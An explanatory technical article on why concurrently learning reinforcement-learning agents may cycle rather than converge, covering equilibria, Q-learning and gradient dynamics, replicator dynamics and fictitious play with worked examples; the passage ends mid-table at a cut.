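# Why reinforcement learners that adapt to one another may never settle, and what this means for deployment

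## Policies, games and the meanings of convergence

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, such as robots in a warehouse, cars at a junction or trading programs in a market. Each agent's reward then depends partly on what the others do. When several agents learn at the same time, which is called concurrent learning, every change in one agent's behaviour alters the problem the others are solving, so the agents may never settle. Researchers also use the word "converge" for several different outcomes, so the terms need defining before the evidence is discussed.

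### One agent in a fixed environment

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, given what it observes. The standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward rule. The transition rule depends only on the current state and action, while the reward rule depends on those and the next state. Neither rule changes over time, and the agent normally starts without knowing either.

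*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) illustrates the parts of a Markov decision process with a corridor of three cells, where the agent can step left or right. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The only reward is 1 for entering the right-hand cell, which ends the task.

The discount factor γ, set here to 0.9, determines how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives t steps from now has weight γ^t, and the sum of these weighted rewards is the discounted return. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the task ends after any given step, for example because a rover's battery fails. Under either interpretation, discounting keeps the total finite in a task that has no end.

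The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected discounted return from taking that action once and then following a stated policy. Suppose the policy is always to step right. From the middle cell, the step succeeds with probability 0.8 and earns 1; otherwise the agent is still in the middle one step later. Its expected return V therefore satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives V ≈ 0.976, and this is the Q-value of stepping right. The same calculation gives 0.857 for the left-hand cell. Stepping left once from the middle and right from then on has a Q-value of 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.857 + 0.2 × 0.976), or about 0.79. Stepping right is better, and since the same holds in the left-hand cell, the policy is optimal.

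An agent that knows the optimal Q-values can act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Every finite MDP therefore has a deterministic optimal policy. When a second agent is added, such a policy is no longer guaranteed to exist.

### Several agents in a shared environment

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, is an MDP with several agents. All agents act at once, the next state depends on all their actions together (the joint action), and each agent has its own reward rule. The joint policy is the list of all agents' policies at one moment.

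Albrecht and colleagues use a foraging task in which two robots move on an 11 by 11 grid that holds two items. Either robot can collect the small item alone. They can collect the large one only if both stand next to it and try at the same time. A robot receives a reward of one third for collecting the small item, and each receives one third when they collect the large one together. The state records where the robots are and which items remain.

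The robots are self-interested in the sense that each maximises its own reward. Those rewards may still be identical for all agents, exactly opposed (a zero-sum game), or related in any other way (a general-sum game). The foraging robots compete for the small item but cooperate on the large one. Drivers at a junction are in a similar position, since they all lose from a crash but each gains from a shorter journey.

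A Markov game with one agent is an MDP, and one with two agents and a single state is a repeated matrix game, in which the agents face the same table of payoffs every round. Much of the theory starts with repeated matrix games because the environment is fixed, so any change comes from the agents' learning. The smallest useful case is matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. The row player wins 1 if the coins match, and the column player wins 1 if they differ.

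| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

### Best responses and equilibria

An agent's best response is a policy that earns it the most against the other agents' current policies. Suppose the column player in matching pennies shows heads with probability q. The row player then earns 2q − 1 on average from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, so its best response is heads if q is above one half and tails if q is below it. At exactly one half, heads and tails both earn 0, and any policy is a best response. The column player's best response is tails if the row player shows heads more than half the time, heads if less, and any policy if exactly half.

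A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the rest. In matching pennies, no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. If both players show heads, the column player gains by switching to tails, and the row player then gains by doing the same. The column player then goes back to heads, the row player follows, and the cycle starts again. The only equilibrium is for each player to show heads half the time, which gives an expected payoff of 0. Neither player has a strict incentive to stay there, since a player whose opponent mixes evenly loses nothing by changing policy.

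The definition carries over to Markov games, with expected discounted return in place of the payoff from one round. When the other agents' policies are held fixed, each agent faces an ordinary MDP, and the joint policy is an equilibrium if no agent could do better by changing its own policy. This test does not establish whether learners would ever reach the equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán traces much of the confusion between the two fields to this distinction, because game theorists treat an equilibrium as a condition of consistency, while reinforcement learning researchers tend to treat it as the point an algorithm should reach.

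Policies in a repeated game can also react to the past. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma (described below), for example, tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. When policies can do this and the agents give enough weight to the future, a great many outcomes become equilibria, because agents can punish anyone who deviates from the agreed course. For now, a policy in a matrix game is just a probability for each action.

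A Nash equilibrium also assumes that the agents randomise independently. A coarse correlated equilibrium drops this assumption. It is a distribution over joint actions from which no agent gains by committing in advance to one fixed action instead. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other, and each can stay on course or leave it. In the version that Albrecht and colleagues use, both get 0 if they crash. If one stays and the other leaves, they get 7 and 2, and if both leave, they get 6 each. When both drivers randomise independently, the equilibrium has each staying with probability one third, for an average of about 4.67. If a shared signal instead chooses with equal probability among the three outcomes without a crash, each driver averages (7 + 2 + 6) / 3 = 5. A driver who ignored the signal and always stayed, or always left, would average about 4.67, so neither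 gains by opting out.

Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the converse is false, and the coarse correlated condition can be very weak. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors always make the same choice as each other, with each of the three choices equally common. Both average 0, and either would still average 0 after switching to a single fixed choice, such as always rock. Their play is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though a player who noticed the pattern could win every round.

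### What "the agents converge" can mean

Suppose the two players of matching pennies follow the loop described above, with one player switching each round. Their joint actions are heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails, tails–heads, and then the cycle repeats. Whether these players "converge" depends on which meaning of convergence we use.

| Claim | What must settle | In the four-step loop |
|---|---|---|
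| Last-iterate convergence | The current joint policy | Fails: one player switches every round |
| Time-average convergence | The running average of past play | Holds: each player's share of heads tends to one half |
| Convergence of payoffs | Either the current payoff or its running average | The average tends to 0; the current payoff alternates between 1 and −1 |
| Convergence to an equilibrium | Whatever settles must also be an equilibrium | Holds for the average; no joint policy actually in use is one |
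| Convergence to a good outcome | Whatever settles must also serve the agents well | Neither player can average above 0 unless the other averages below it |

The learners' policies can cycle forever while their average stays at the equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues use last-iterate convergence as their main standard and list the other types as weaker substitutes, which theorists often use when an algorithm cannot meet the main standard. They also list a variant in which the average of play approaches a set of solutions, such as the coarse correlated equilibria, but may keep moving within that set.

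Under an old learning rule called fictitious play, the players' average behaviour can converge while their choices keep changing. Each player assumes that the opponent will go on choosing actions with the frequencies seen so far, and plays the best reply to those frequencies. In a rock-paper-scissors example from Albrecht and colleagues, both players open with rock, then play paper for three rounds and scissors for five, and return to rock. The frequencies approach one third each, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium, but the choices never stop rotating. Because both players start the same way and follow the same rule, every round is a draw, so a chart of either player's reward would be flat from the first round.

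In complex games, researchers rarely check for convergence directly. They plot reward against training time and look for the curve to level off. Albrecht and colleagues caution that such a curve may not establish any relation to a solution of the game. Garrido-Merchán writes that learners that cannot randomise will cycle in matching pennies for as long as training lasts, and that a flat reward curve from such a run is a sign of the cycle. To find out whether the policies are still changing, an engineer has to examine the policies themselves.

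Policies that have stopped changing may still not be in equilibrium. Training usually ends when a budget runs out or when updates become small, and neither event shows that the agents are playing best responses. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that reinforcement learning algorithms can settle on inferior policies with no warning sign, which is true even for a single agent. Policies that are almost in equilibrium can also have payoffs far from those of any exact equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues construct a game whose only Nash equilibrium gives each agent a payoff of 100, but which also has a joint policy that gives each agent 1 and from which no agent can gain more than 1 by deviating alone.

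Finally, an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting is the best response to either choice, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, even though both players would do better if both cooperated. Other games have several equilibria, some with higher rewards than others. If two agents get 10 for choosing the same one of two actions and 0 otherwise, they can settle on either action and get 10, or each choose by coin toss and get 5 on average. Agents that never settle can also do better than they would at an equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues cite an analysis of idealised Q-learners, agents that learn Q-values from experience, which can play the Prisoner's Dilemma chaotically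 and still get a higher average reward than the equilibrium gives.

### Learning before and after release

Albrecht and colleagues distinguish training, when the policies change, from execution, when the agents act on what they have learned. Developers often train all the agents together in a simulator, where the training program can use every agent's observations, and then release policies that each use only their own agent's observations. A frozen policy is one that its developer no longer updates after release.

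Freezing the joint policy stops it from changing, but the outcome depends on when it is frozen. Freezing the four-step loop of matching pennies at heads–heads makes the column player lose every round for as long as the freeze lasts, while freezing it one step later makes the row player lose. Time-average convergence is very useful to a developer who controls both players, because the developer can release the average of past play rather than the latest policy. Each player then shows heads at random half the time, and the pair is in equilibrium.

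Convergence of the average policy is much less useful when agents keep learning after release, particularly when they belong to different owners, as trading programs in a financial market do. No one can then put the average into effect. Customers and competitors face whatever policy an agent is currently using, and an outcome that is tolerable on average may include long periods that are not.

A frozen policy can still produce changing behaviour. Tit-for-tat is a fixed rule, but its actions change with the opponent's. A single learner among frozen agents faces a fixed problem, an ordinary MDP, provided that the state includes whatever the frozen policies react to. If a second agent is also learning, neither learner's problem is fixed, because each one's policy is part of the other's environment.

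## Why one learner settles and what a second learner changes

Most reinforcement learning methods work in one of two ways. Value-learning methods estimate how much each action is worth and choose the action with the highest estimate. Gradient-learning methods adjust the policy directly, in whichever direction raises the expected return. For each approach, there is an argument that learning settles when a single agent learns in a fixed environment. Each argument depends on a different assumption that no longer holds when a second agent is also learning.

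### Value learning with one agent

The optimal Q-value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the best action in the next state. Q-values appear on both sides of this relation, so an agent cannot simply read them off. It can, however, start from any table of guesses, put them into the right-hand side and use the results as its next table. The rule that turns one table into the next is the Bellman optimality operator, T:

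(Tq)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max q(s′, a′)

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The sum is over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each.

Each application of T reduces the largest error in the table to at most γ times its previous size. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that no guess is wrong by more than 10. The estimated value of the best action in any next state is then also wrong by at most 10, because changing every number in a list by at most 10 changes the largest by at most 10. Averaging over next states cannot increase the error, and the reward term adds none, so multiplying by 0.9 leaves an error of at most 9. A second application leaves at most 8.1, and after 44 applications the error is below 0.1. With γ at 0.99, the same improvement can take 459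 applications.

Mathematicians call such a rule a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, meaning a table that T leaves unchanged. There can't be two, because T would have to shrink the distance between them while leaving both unchanged. The fixed point is the table of optimal Q-values. In the three-cell corridor, if the table starts with all zeros, the first three applications of T raise the estimate for stepping right from the middle cell to 0.8, 0.944 and then 0.970. The true value is 0.976.

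An agent has to know the reward and transition rules to apply T exactly. Q-learning doesn't need these rules because it learns from samples. After each action, the agent adds the reward it received to γ times its highest estimate for the state it reached, and moves its old estimate towards that total. The step size is the fraction of the gap it closes. In the tabular version, the agent keeps a separate estimate for every pair of state and action.

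*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) gives the two standard conditions for convergence. The agent must keep trying every action indefinitely (in every state, if there are several), and the step sizes must shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. A step size of 1/n at the nth trial meets the second condition. The infinite sum lets an estimate recover from any starting error, while the finite sum of squares makes the noise from individual samples fade.

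The proof combines the contraction with the fading noise. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026), which deals with tasks of reaching a target state, sketches it as a series of shrinking bounds on the error. Suppose the error stays below a bound X from some point on. The contraction pulls it towards βX, where β is the contraction factor, and the accumulated noise eventually stays below δX, where δ is small. The error therefore falls below a new bound of (β + 2δ)X, and the argument repeats with that bound. If β is 0.9 and δ is 0.04, each bound is 98% of the last, so the bounds shrink to zero.

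*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) shows that once the estimates converge, the quality of the policy that picks the highest one converges too. The agent does not need exact values to choose correctly. In the middle cell of the corridor, stepping right is worth 0.976 and stepping left about 0.79, so the agent will step right as long as both errors are below 0.09. Convergence can still be slow. Rawat notes that the error shrinks geometrically when T is applied exactly, but the guarantee for learning from samples is only sublinear.

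Convergence proofs are easy to get wrong. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) lists peer-reviewed results that turned out to contain serious errors, and gives the first computer-checked proof that Q-learning converges with probability 1. The proof covers a finite MDP in which the agent explores with a fixed policy, and it assumes that the reward and transition rules never change. If they did, there would be no single table of values for the estimates to approach.

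### A second learner moves the target

In matching pennies, heads is worth 2q − 1 to the row player, where q is the column player's probability of heads. When q is 0.6, heads is worth 0.2 and tails −0.2. If the column player learns from its losses and lowers q to 0.4, heads is worth −0.2 and tails 0.2. The row player's best action has changed from heads to tails, although neither the rules of the game nor its own policy has changed.

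*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point for Markov games in general: an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays fixed, because other agents have updated theirs. Garrido-Merchán describes the effect on the Bellman operator. The operator has a fixed point while the other agents' policies are fixed, but that point moves each time they learn. The contraction still pulls the estimates towards the values that are correct for the others' current policies, but those values may soon be out of date.

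The shrinking step sizes that the single-agent proof needs make the problem worse by slowing the learner's response to change. Suppose the row player has tried heads 1,000 times with q at 0.6, using a step size of 1/n, which averages all the payoffs. Its estimate for heads is about 0.2. If q now drops to 0.4, the estimate takes roughly another 1,000 trials of heads to fall to zero, and even then it is wrong, because it averages payoffs from before and after the change.

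With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate reacts much faster, and on average it reaches zero after about seven trials. But the noise never disappears, because each new win or loss always moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward that result. With q held at 0.6, the estimate would fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.22, which is larger than the value of 0.2 the player is trying to measure. A learner in a changing environment therefore has to balance reacting quickly against keeping a steady estimate.

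Many modern methods also store past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. In a fixed environment, old experience is as useful as new experience. Garrido-Merchán points out that when the other agents are learning, the buffer holds the results of a joint policy that the agents no longer follow.

### Gradient learning with one agent

Gradient learning settles for a different reason. Let J be the expected return as a function of the policy's adjustable numbers, such as its action probabilities. The gradient of J is the list of rates at which J changes with each number, and gradient ascent moves the numbers a small step in the gradient's direction. In the limit of very small steps, J rises at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, which is never negative and is zero only where the gradient is zero.

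The policy therefore cannot cycle. Returning to an earlier point would mean returning to an earlier value of J, but J has been rising the whole time. J also has a ceiling when rewards are bounded and discounted, so it cannot keep rising at a steady rate forever. The policy may end up on a minor peak or a plateau rather than at the best policy.

The steps must be small enough for this to work. Suppose J = −x², which has its peak at x = 0 and a gradient of −2x. A step size of 0.1 moves x to 0.8x, so each step removes a fifth of the distance to the peak. A step size of 1 moves x to −x, so the learner jumps back and forth across the peak forever. With any larger step size, the learner moves further from the peak each time. In practice, agents also estimate the gradient from samples, so J rises only on average.

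### Two learners climb two functions

When two agents use gradient ascent, each adjusts only its own policy to increase its own expected return. In matching pennies, let p and q be the row and column players' probabilities of heads. The row player's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and the column player's is the negative of that. The row player therefore changes p in proportion to 2(2q − 1), and the column player changes q in proportion to −2(2p − 1).

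Together, these two expressions look like the gradient of a single function of p and q. To check whether they are, we can compute how each player's gradient changes with each probability. The table of these rates of change is the Jacobian.

| | Response to a rise in p | Response to a rise in q |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player's gradient** | 0 | 4 |
| **Column player's gradient** | −4 | 0 |

If both gradients came from a single smooth function, the top-right and bottom-left entries would have to be equal, because each would come from differentiating that function once by p and once by q, and the order doesn't matter. In a game, the top-right entry comes from the row player's payoff and the bottom-left from the column player's, so they can differ. Here they have opposite signs, because more heads from the column player makes heads more attractive to the row player, while more heads from the row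 player makes heads less attractive to the column player.

If the Jacobian is asymmetric, therefore, there is no single function that both players are climbing, and the argument against cycles no longer applies. In matching pennies, with very small steps, the policies loop around the even mixture, and no function can rise all the way round a closed loop. Zhang, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning*, also state the converse. If the Jacobian is symmetric throughout an open region without holes, the agents' combined updates are the gradient of some function there. They split any Jacobian into symmetric and antisymmetric parts, and use the antisymmetric part as a local warning sign of cyclic behaviour. The Jacobian of matching pennies is entirely antisymmetric.

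The lack of a shared function is only a warning sign, though, because learners can settle without one. Suppose one player chooses a number x and receives −x²/2 + xy, while the other chooses y and receives −y²/2 − xy. Their gradients are y − x and −x − y. The off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian are 1 and −1, so the players again have no shared function to climb. However, as both follow their gradients, x² + y² falls at a rate of 2(x² + y²), and they spiral in towards zero. The squared terms in their payoffs penalise large numbers strongly enough to overcome the rotation caused by the xy terms.

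Even self-interested learners can have a symmetric Jacobian. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, let p and q be the two players' probabilities of cooperating. Their gradients are −1 − q and −1 − p, so both off-diagonal entries are −1. This makes it a potential game, in which one shared function tracks every player's gains. Both gradients are always negative, so the players cooperate less and less until they both defect, and they stay there.

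### A single learner can also diverge

The contrast between one learner and two is less sharp in problems too large for a table of values. Engineers then calculate the values with a formula that has adjustable parameters, usually a neural network, which is called function approximation. Rawat notes that reinforcement learning has no global convergence guarantees outside the tabular setting, even for one agent.

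Even without a second learner, an agent's own updates can move its target and keep it from settling. Suppose an agent estimates the value of one state as w and of another as 2w, where w is the only parameter. All rewards are zero, so the correct value of w is zero. The agent updates w only after moves from the first state to the second. With γ at 0.9, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. A step size of 0.1 then changes w to w + 0.1 × (1.8w − w) = 1.08w. Each update raises the target by more than it raises the estimate, and the error grows tenfold in 30 updates.

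In the example, the agent uses function approximation, builds its targets from its own estimates, and updates states in different proportions from those in which its policy visits them. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad, and Rawat presents it as the central challenge in the field's theory. Removing one feature can restore convergence. Zhang's computer-checked proofs include one for a method that uses a linear formula to learn the value of a fixed policy from data generated by that policy.

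A multi-agent system may fail to settle for reasons other than the agents' adaptation to one another. To test for this, an engineer can freeze every agent but one and continue training. If that agent still fails to settle, at least part of the problem lies in the single-agent method or its settings.

### Two learners can settle despite moving targets

A learner can still converge when its target moves, although the simple proof of convergence no longer applies. Suppose the other agents' learning shifts the correct table by at most d between applications of the Bellman operator. With γ at 0.9, each application removes at least a tenth of the error and each shift adds at most d, so in the long run the error is no more than about 10d. If the shifts shrink to zero, the error does too. But the shifts come from the other agents' learning, so no agent can be sure of settling unless the others do.

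Claus and Boutilier studied a case in which two learners do settle. Two agents repeatedly choose between two actions and share a reward of 10 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. Each runs Q-learning and ignores the other. Both start by choosing almost at random, with a preference for actions that have earned high rewards, and gradually explore less. At first each action is worth about 5 to either agent, because the partner matches it half the time. As soon as one agent starts to favour an action, that action becomes more valuable to the other, which then starts to favour it too. In 100 trials the agents learned to coordinate quickly, on each of the two actions about half the time, and the values of the chosen actions rose from 5 towards 10. Giving the agents information about each other's actions helped only slightly.

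The agents take a less direct route in the climbing game, where they also share every reward but have three actions each. The best joint action gives a reward of 11, but if only one agent plays its part, both can receive −30. The agents soon avoid these risky actions and start with a joint action that gives 5. Then one agent finds a better reply, which raises the reward to 6, and the other responds with a change that raises it to 7. They stay there because neither can improve on 7 by changing alone.

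Claus and Boutilier conclude that such learners almost surely reach an equilibrium in any repeated game with fully shared rewards. Their theorem requires, on top of the usual Q-learning conditions, that each agent keep some chance of choosing every action while its overall rate of exploration fades to zero. They argue informally that agents would need a dense run of exploratory moves to leave an equilibrium, which becomes less and less likely, whereas they can leave any other joint action when one agent explores alone and finds something better. They warn that the guarantee may have little practical value in complex games, since fading exploration also slows useful changes.

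Fictitious play also converges in some games, even though each player wrongly treats the other's policy as fixed. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) reviews proofs that the players' beliefs converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in games with identical rewards. In some other games, the beliefs do not converge.

One of the zero-sum proofs is based on a continuous-time version of the process and the total amount the players could gain by each switching to a best response. In matching pennies this total is |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|, which measures how far the two players are from mixing evenly. Neither player is trying to reduce the total, but their combined adjustments bring it to zero. Convergence proofs for several learners usually need a quantity like this, and it has to come from the structure of the game because no single agent's objective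 provides it.

### Freezing the others or combining the rewards

If all the other agents stop learning, the single-agent guarantee holds again, because the remaining agent faces an ordinary MDP. Garrido-Merchán shows that this MDP's rewards and transition probabilities are averages over the others' fixed policies. But if those policies rely on a memory that the agent cannot observe, it faces a harder problem with a partly hidden state, and the simple Q-learning guarantee does not apply.

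Suppose a learner plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a frozen copy of tit-for-tat. The only state it needs is its own last move. With γ at 0.9 and a cooperative start, cooperating forever earns 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. Defecting forever earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 14. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns about 26. Cooperation is the optimal policy, and tabular Q-learning will find it under the usual conditions. If the opponent starts learning again, neither the calculation nor the guarantee holds.

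The rotation in gradient learning also disappears if one controller sets every agent's policy and maximises their total reward. The controller climbs a single function, so the Jacobian of the gradient is symmetric. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the total is 2 + 3p + 3q − 2pq. Its partial derivatives, 3 − 2q and 3 − 2p, are always positive, so the controller moves both players to full cooperation. In matching pennies, the total is always zero, so the gradient is zero and the controller leaves both players' policies unchanged.

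Value learning benefits in the same way, because a controller that chooses joint actions to maximise one reward faces an ordinary MDP. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this result depends on central control as well as a common reward. In the game where two agents earn 10 by matching, both matching pairs are optimal, and a controller can pick either. If the agents choose separately and have no shared way of breaking ties, they may pick actions from different pairs and earn nothing. Competing firms face a more basic obstacle, since no firm controls the others' agents and none has agreed to maximise their combined reward.

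## Cycles in repeated games without states

Repeated matrix games have no states and are small enough for exact calculation, so we can follow the players' path step by step and check whether their average play settles when the path does not.

### Gradient learning in matching pennies

Let x and y be the amounts by which the row and column players' probabilities of heads exceed one half. In these terms the row player's expected payoff is 4xy, the column player's is −4xy, and their gradients are 4y and −4x. If both take a gradient step of size h at the same moment, x becomes x + 4hy and y becomes y − 4hx. The squared distance from the equilibrium is now

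(x + 4hy)² + (y − 4hx)² = (1 + 16h²)(x² + y²)

The cross terms cancel, so every step takes the players further from the equilibrium. With h at 0.05, the squared distance grows by 4% per step. A pair that starts 0.1 from the equilibrium is 0.5 away after about 82 steps and has circled it just over two and a half times. Soon afterwards, one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. The players then move along the edge of the square of possible policies until the gradient changes sign, and continue around the equilibrium.

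A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but cannot reverse it. With h at 0.005, the distance grows by about 6.5% per lap instead of 87%, and the same outward movement takes about 8,000 steps. In the limit of infinitely small steps, x changes at a rate of 4y and y at a rate of −4x. The rate of change of x² + y² is then 8xy − 8xy = 0, so the players circle at their starting distance.

Shrinking the steps over time does not help either. Suppose the step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, the condition that lets a single Q-learner settle. The factors 1 + 16h² then have a finite product, so the distance levels off. But the players turn through an angle of about 4h at each step, and those angles add up without limit. Unless they reach an edge first, they end up circling forever at a nearly constant distance.

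### Every game with two players and two actions

Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, worked out how gradient learning behaves in every game of this size. Each player's gradient is a linear function of the other player's probability. Let u be the slope for the row player and u′ for the column player. These slopes are the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian, 4 and −4 in matching pennies. With very small steps, the shape of the path depends on the sign of the product uu′.

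| Product of u and u′ | Example | Path of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Prisoner's Dilemma (−1 and −1); earning 10 each by matching (20 and 20) | Except from special starting points, they move to the edge of the square and stop |
| Zero | A game in which one player's gain from switching actions is the same whatever the other does | They move to the edge and stop |
| Negative | Matching pennies (4 and −4) | They follow ellipses around the point where both gradients are zero |

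In the negative case, if the centre of the ellipses lies outside the square of possible policies or on its edge, the players run into an edge and stop there. If the centre lies inside, it is a Nash equilibrium, and the players circle it unless they start exactly on it. A path that starts too far out hits an edge, slides along it and ends on the largest ellipse that fits inside the square.

Singh and colleagues prove that either the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, or they keep moving and each player's average payoff converges to its payoff at an equilibrium. The second case occurs in matching pennies, where the policies circle the centre at a distance r. The row player's payoff rises and falls between 2r² and −2r² twice per lap, and the positive and negative stretches cancel. When r is 0.4, the payoff swings between 0.32 and −0.32 but averages 0 over a lap, which is the equilibrium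 payoff.

Singh and colleagues extend the result to finite steps that shrink over time, and sketch the proof. They also assume that both players know the payoffs and can see each other's current probabilities, which real learners usually have to estimate. The main restriction is the size of the game, because the averages may never settle with a third action or a third player.

### Recurrence in zero-sum games

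A version of gradient learning belongs to a family of rules called follow the regularised leader. A player using such a rule scores each action by the total it would have earned so far. The player then chooses the policy with the highest expected score after subtracting a penalty, the regulariser, that favours mixing actions. If the penalty is based on the squares of the policy's probabilities, the rule resembles gradient ascent. If it is based on their entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy mixes actions, the rule is called multiplicative weights, and each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score.

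In the limit of very small steps, multiplicative weights becomes the replicator dynamic, which biologists use to model natural selection. In this dynamic, the probability of each action grows at a percentage rate equal to the action's payoff minus the policy's average payoff. Garrido-Merchán notes that a simple reinforcement learning rule has the same limit. Under that rule, a player raises the probability of the action it just took in proportion to the payoff it received.

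In matching pennies, the replicator dynamic changes p at a rate of p(1 − p)(4q − 2) and q at a rate of −q(1 − q)(4p − 2). The product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) therefore stays constant. If the players start with p at 0.8 and q at 0.5, the product is 0.04. It is 0.0625 at the equilibrium and zero at the edges, so the players can reach neither. They move around a closed loop on which p swings between 0.2 and 0.8.

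Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved a general version of this result in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (2017). It applies to the continuous-time form of every rule in the family, in any two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, meaning one in which both players use all their actions. From almost every starting point, the joint policy returns infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to where it began. This property, called Poincaré recurrence, rules out convergence except in trivial cases.

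The proof has two parts. The first is a conserved quantity, like the product above, that keeps the differences between the players' scores within bounds. Its rate of change is the sum of both players' current payoffs minus the sum of what their equilibrium policies would earn against the other's current policy. In a zero-sum game, the current payoffs add up to zero. At an interior equilibrium, each player uses all its actions, so it must be indifferent between them. Each equilibrium policy therefore earns a fixed amount whatever the opponent does, and these two amounts also add up to zero.

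When each player has two actions, a conserved quantity is enough to force the path into a loop. In larger games it only confines the path to a surface, on which the players might still drift towards a resting point. The other part of the proof rules this out by showing that the motion preserves volume. A player's scores change according to what the other player does, not according to its own scores, which is why the diagonal entries of the matching pennies Jacobian are zero. A set of starting points can therefore stretch and bend as it moves, but its volume in the space of score differences stays the same, so it can't collapse onto a point. Henri Poincaré showed in 1890 that motion which preserves volume and stays within bounds must, from almost every starting point, keep returning close to where it started.

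This result still holds if the two players use different regularisers. It also holds for networks of players in which every linked pair plays a zero-sum game, provided the whole game has an interior equilibrium. If a two-player zero-sum game has no interior equilibrium, the players gradually stop using the actions that no equilibrium uses and then keep moving among the rest. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that the policies can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each player always plays the same action.

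Finite steps change the result, as they did for gradient ascent. Cheung proves in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* that with any constant step size the policies move to the boundary, where at least one action has a probability of zero. Garrido-Merchán ran multiplicative weights on rock-paper-scissors with a step size of 0.1. After 2,000 steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium, a standard measure of distance, had risen from 0.036 to 1.20 summed over both players, and one player's probability of rock had dropped from 0.40 to 0.14.

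Memory can also push the players away from equilibrium, even with very small learning steps. Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2023), in *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium*, let each player choose according to what both did in the previous round, so a policy for matching pennies consists of four probabilities instead of one. The game still has only one equilibrium, in which both players ignore their memories and mix evenly. In the analysis and the simulations, the learners moved away from it and ended up in cycles, with long periods near the boundary of the strategy space. Memory gives both players more ways to exploit each other, and in this case the extra flexibility made the pair less stable.

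### Why the averages converge in zero-sum games

The players' average policies still approach an equilibrium, because each player has low regret. A player's regret is how much more the best fixed action would have earned on average than the player did. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that after time t, regret is at most Ω/t whatever the opponent does, where Ω is the range of the regulariser. For the replicator dynamic with two actions, Ω is about 0.69, so regret is below 0.007 by time 100.

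Suppose neither player's regret exceeds ε. A fixed action's average payoff equals its payoff against the opponent's average policy. So the row player's best payoff against the column player's average policy is at most ε above the row player's actual average payoff, and the same holds with the roles reversed. The game is zero-sum, so the actual payoffs cancel when these two bounds are added, and the two best payoffs sum to at most 2ε. If both players used their average policies, their payoffs would also sum to zero, so the total they could gain by deviating is at most 2ε. As ε shrinks, the average policies approach the set of equilibria.

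This argument fails at the addition step when the players' payoffs don't sum to zero. Low regret then guarantees only that the record of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite an example of such an equilibrium in which the players use only strictly dominated actions, which do worse than some alternative no matter what the opponent does.

### Games in which the averages cycle too

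Researchers long hoped that fictitious play would explain how players reach an equilibrium. Lloyd Shapley ended that hope in 1964 with a game in which each player has three actions. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) describes it as a relative of rock-paper-scissors whose only equilibrium is unstable. Players who start near that equilibrium move away from it in a spiral, towards a cycle of six joint actions.

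Shapley specified the game by the order of its payoffs, so any numbers in the right order will do. One version is rock-paper-scissors in which a tie is the worst result for both players. A win pays 2, a loss pays 1 and a tie pays 0. The only equilibrium is for both to mix evenly, which gives each of them an average of 1. Under fictitious play, however, the players can follow this cycle:

| Step | Row plays | Column plays | Winner | Next change |
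|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | Column | Row switches to scissors |
| 2 | Scissors | Paper | Row | Column switches to rock |
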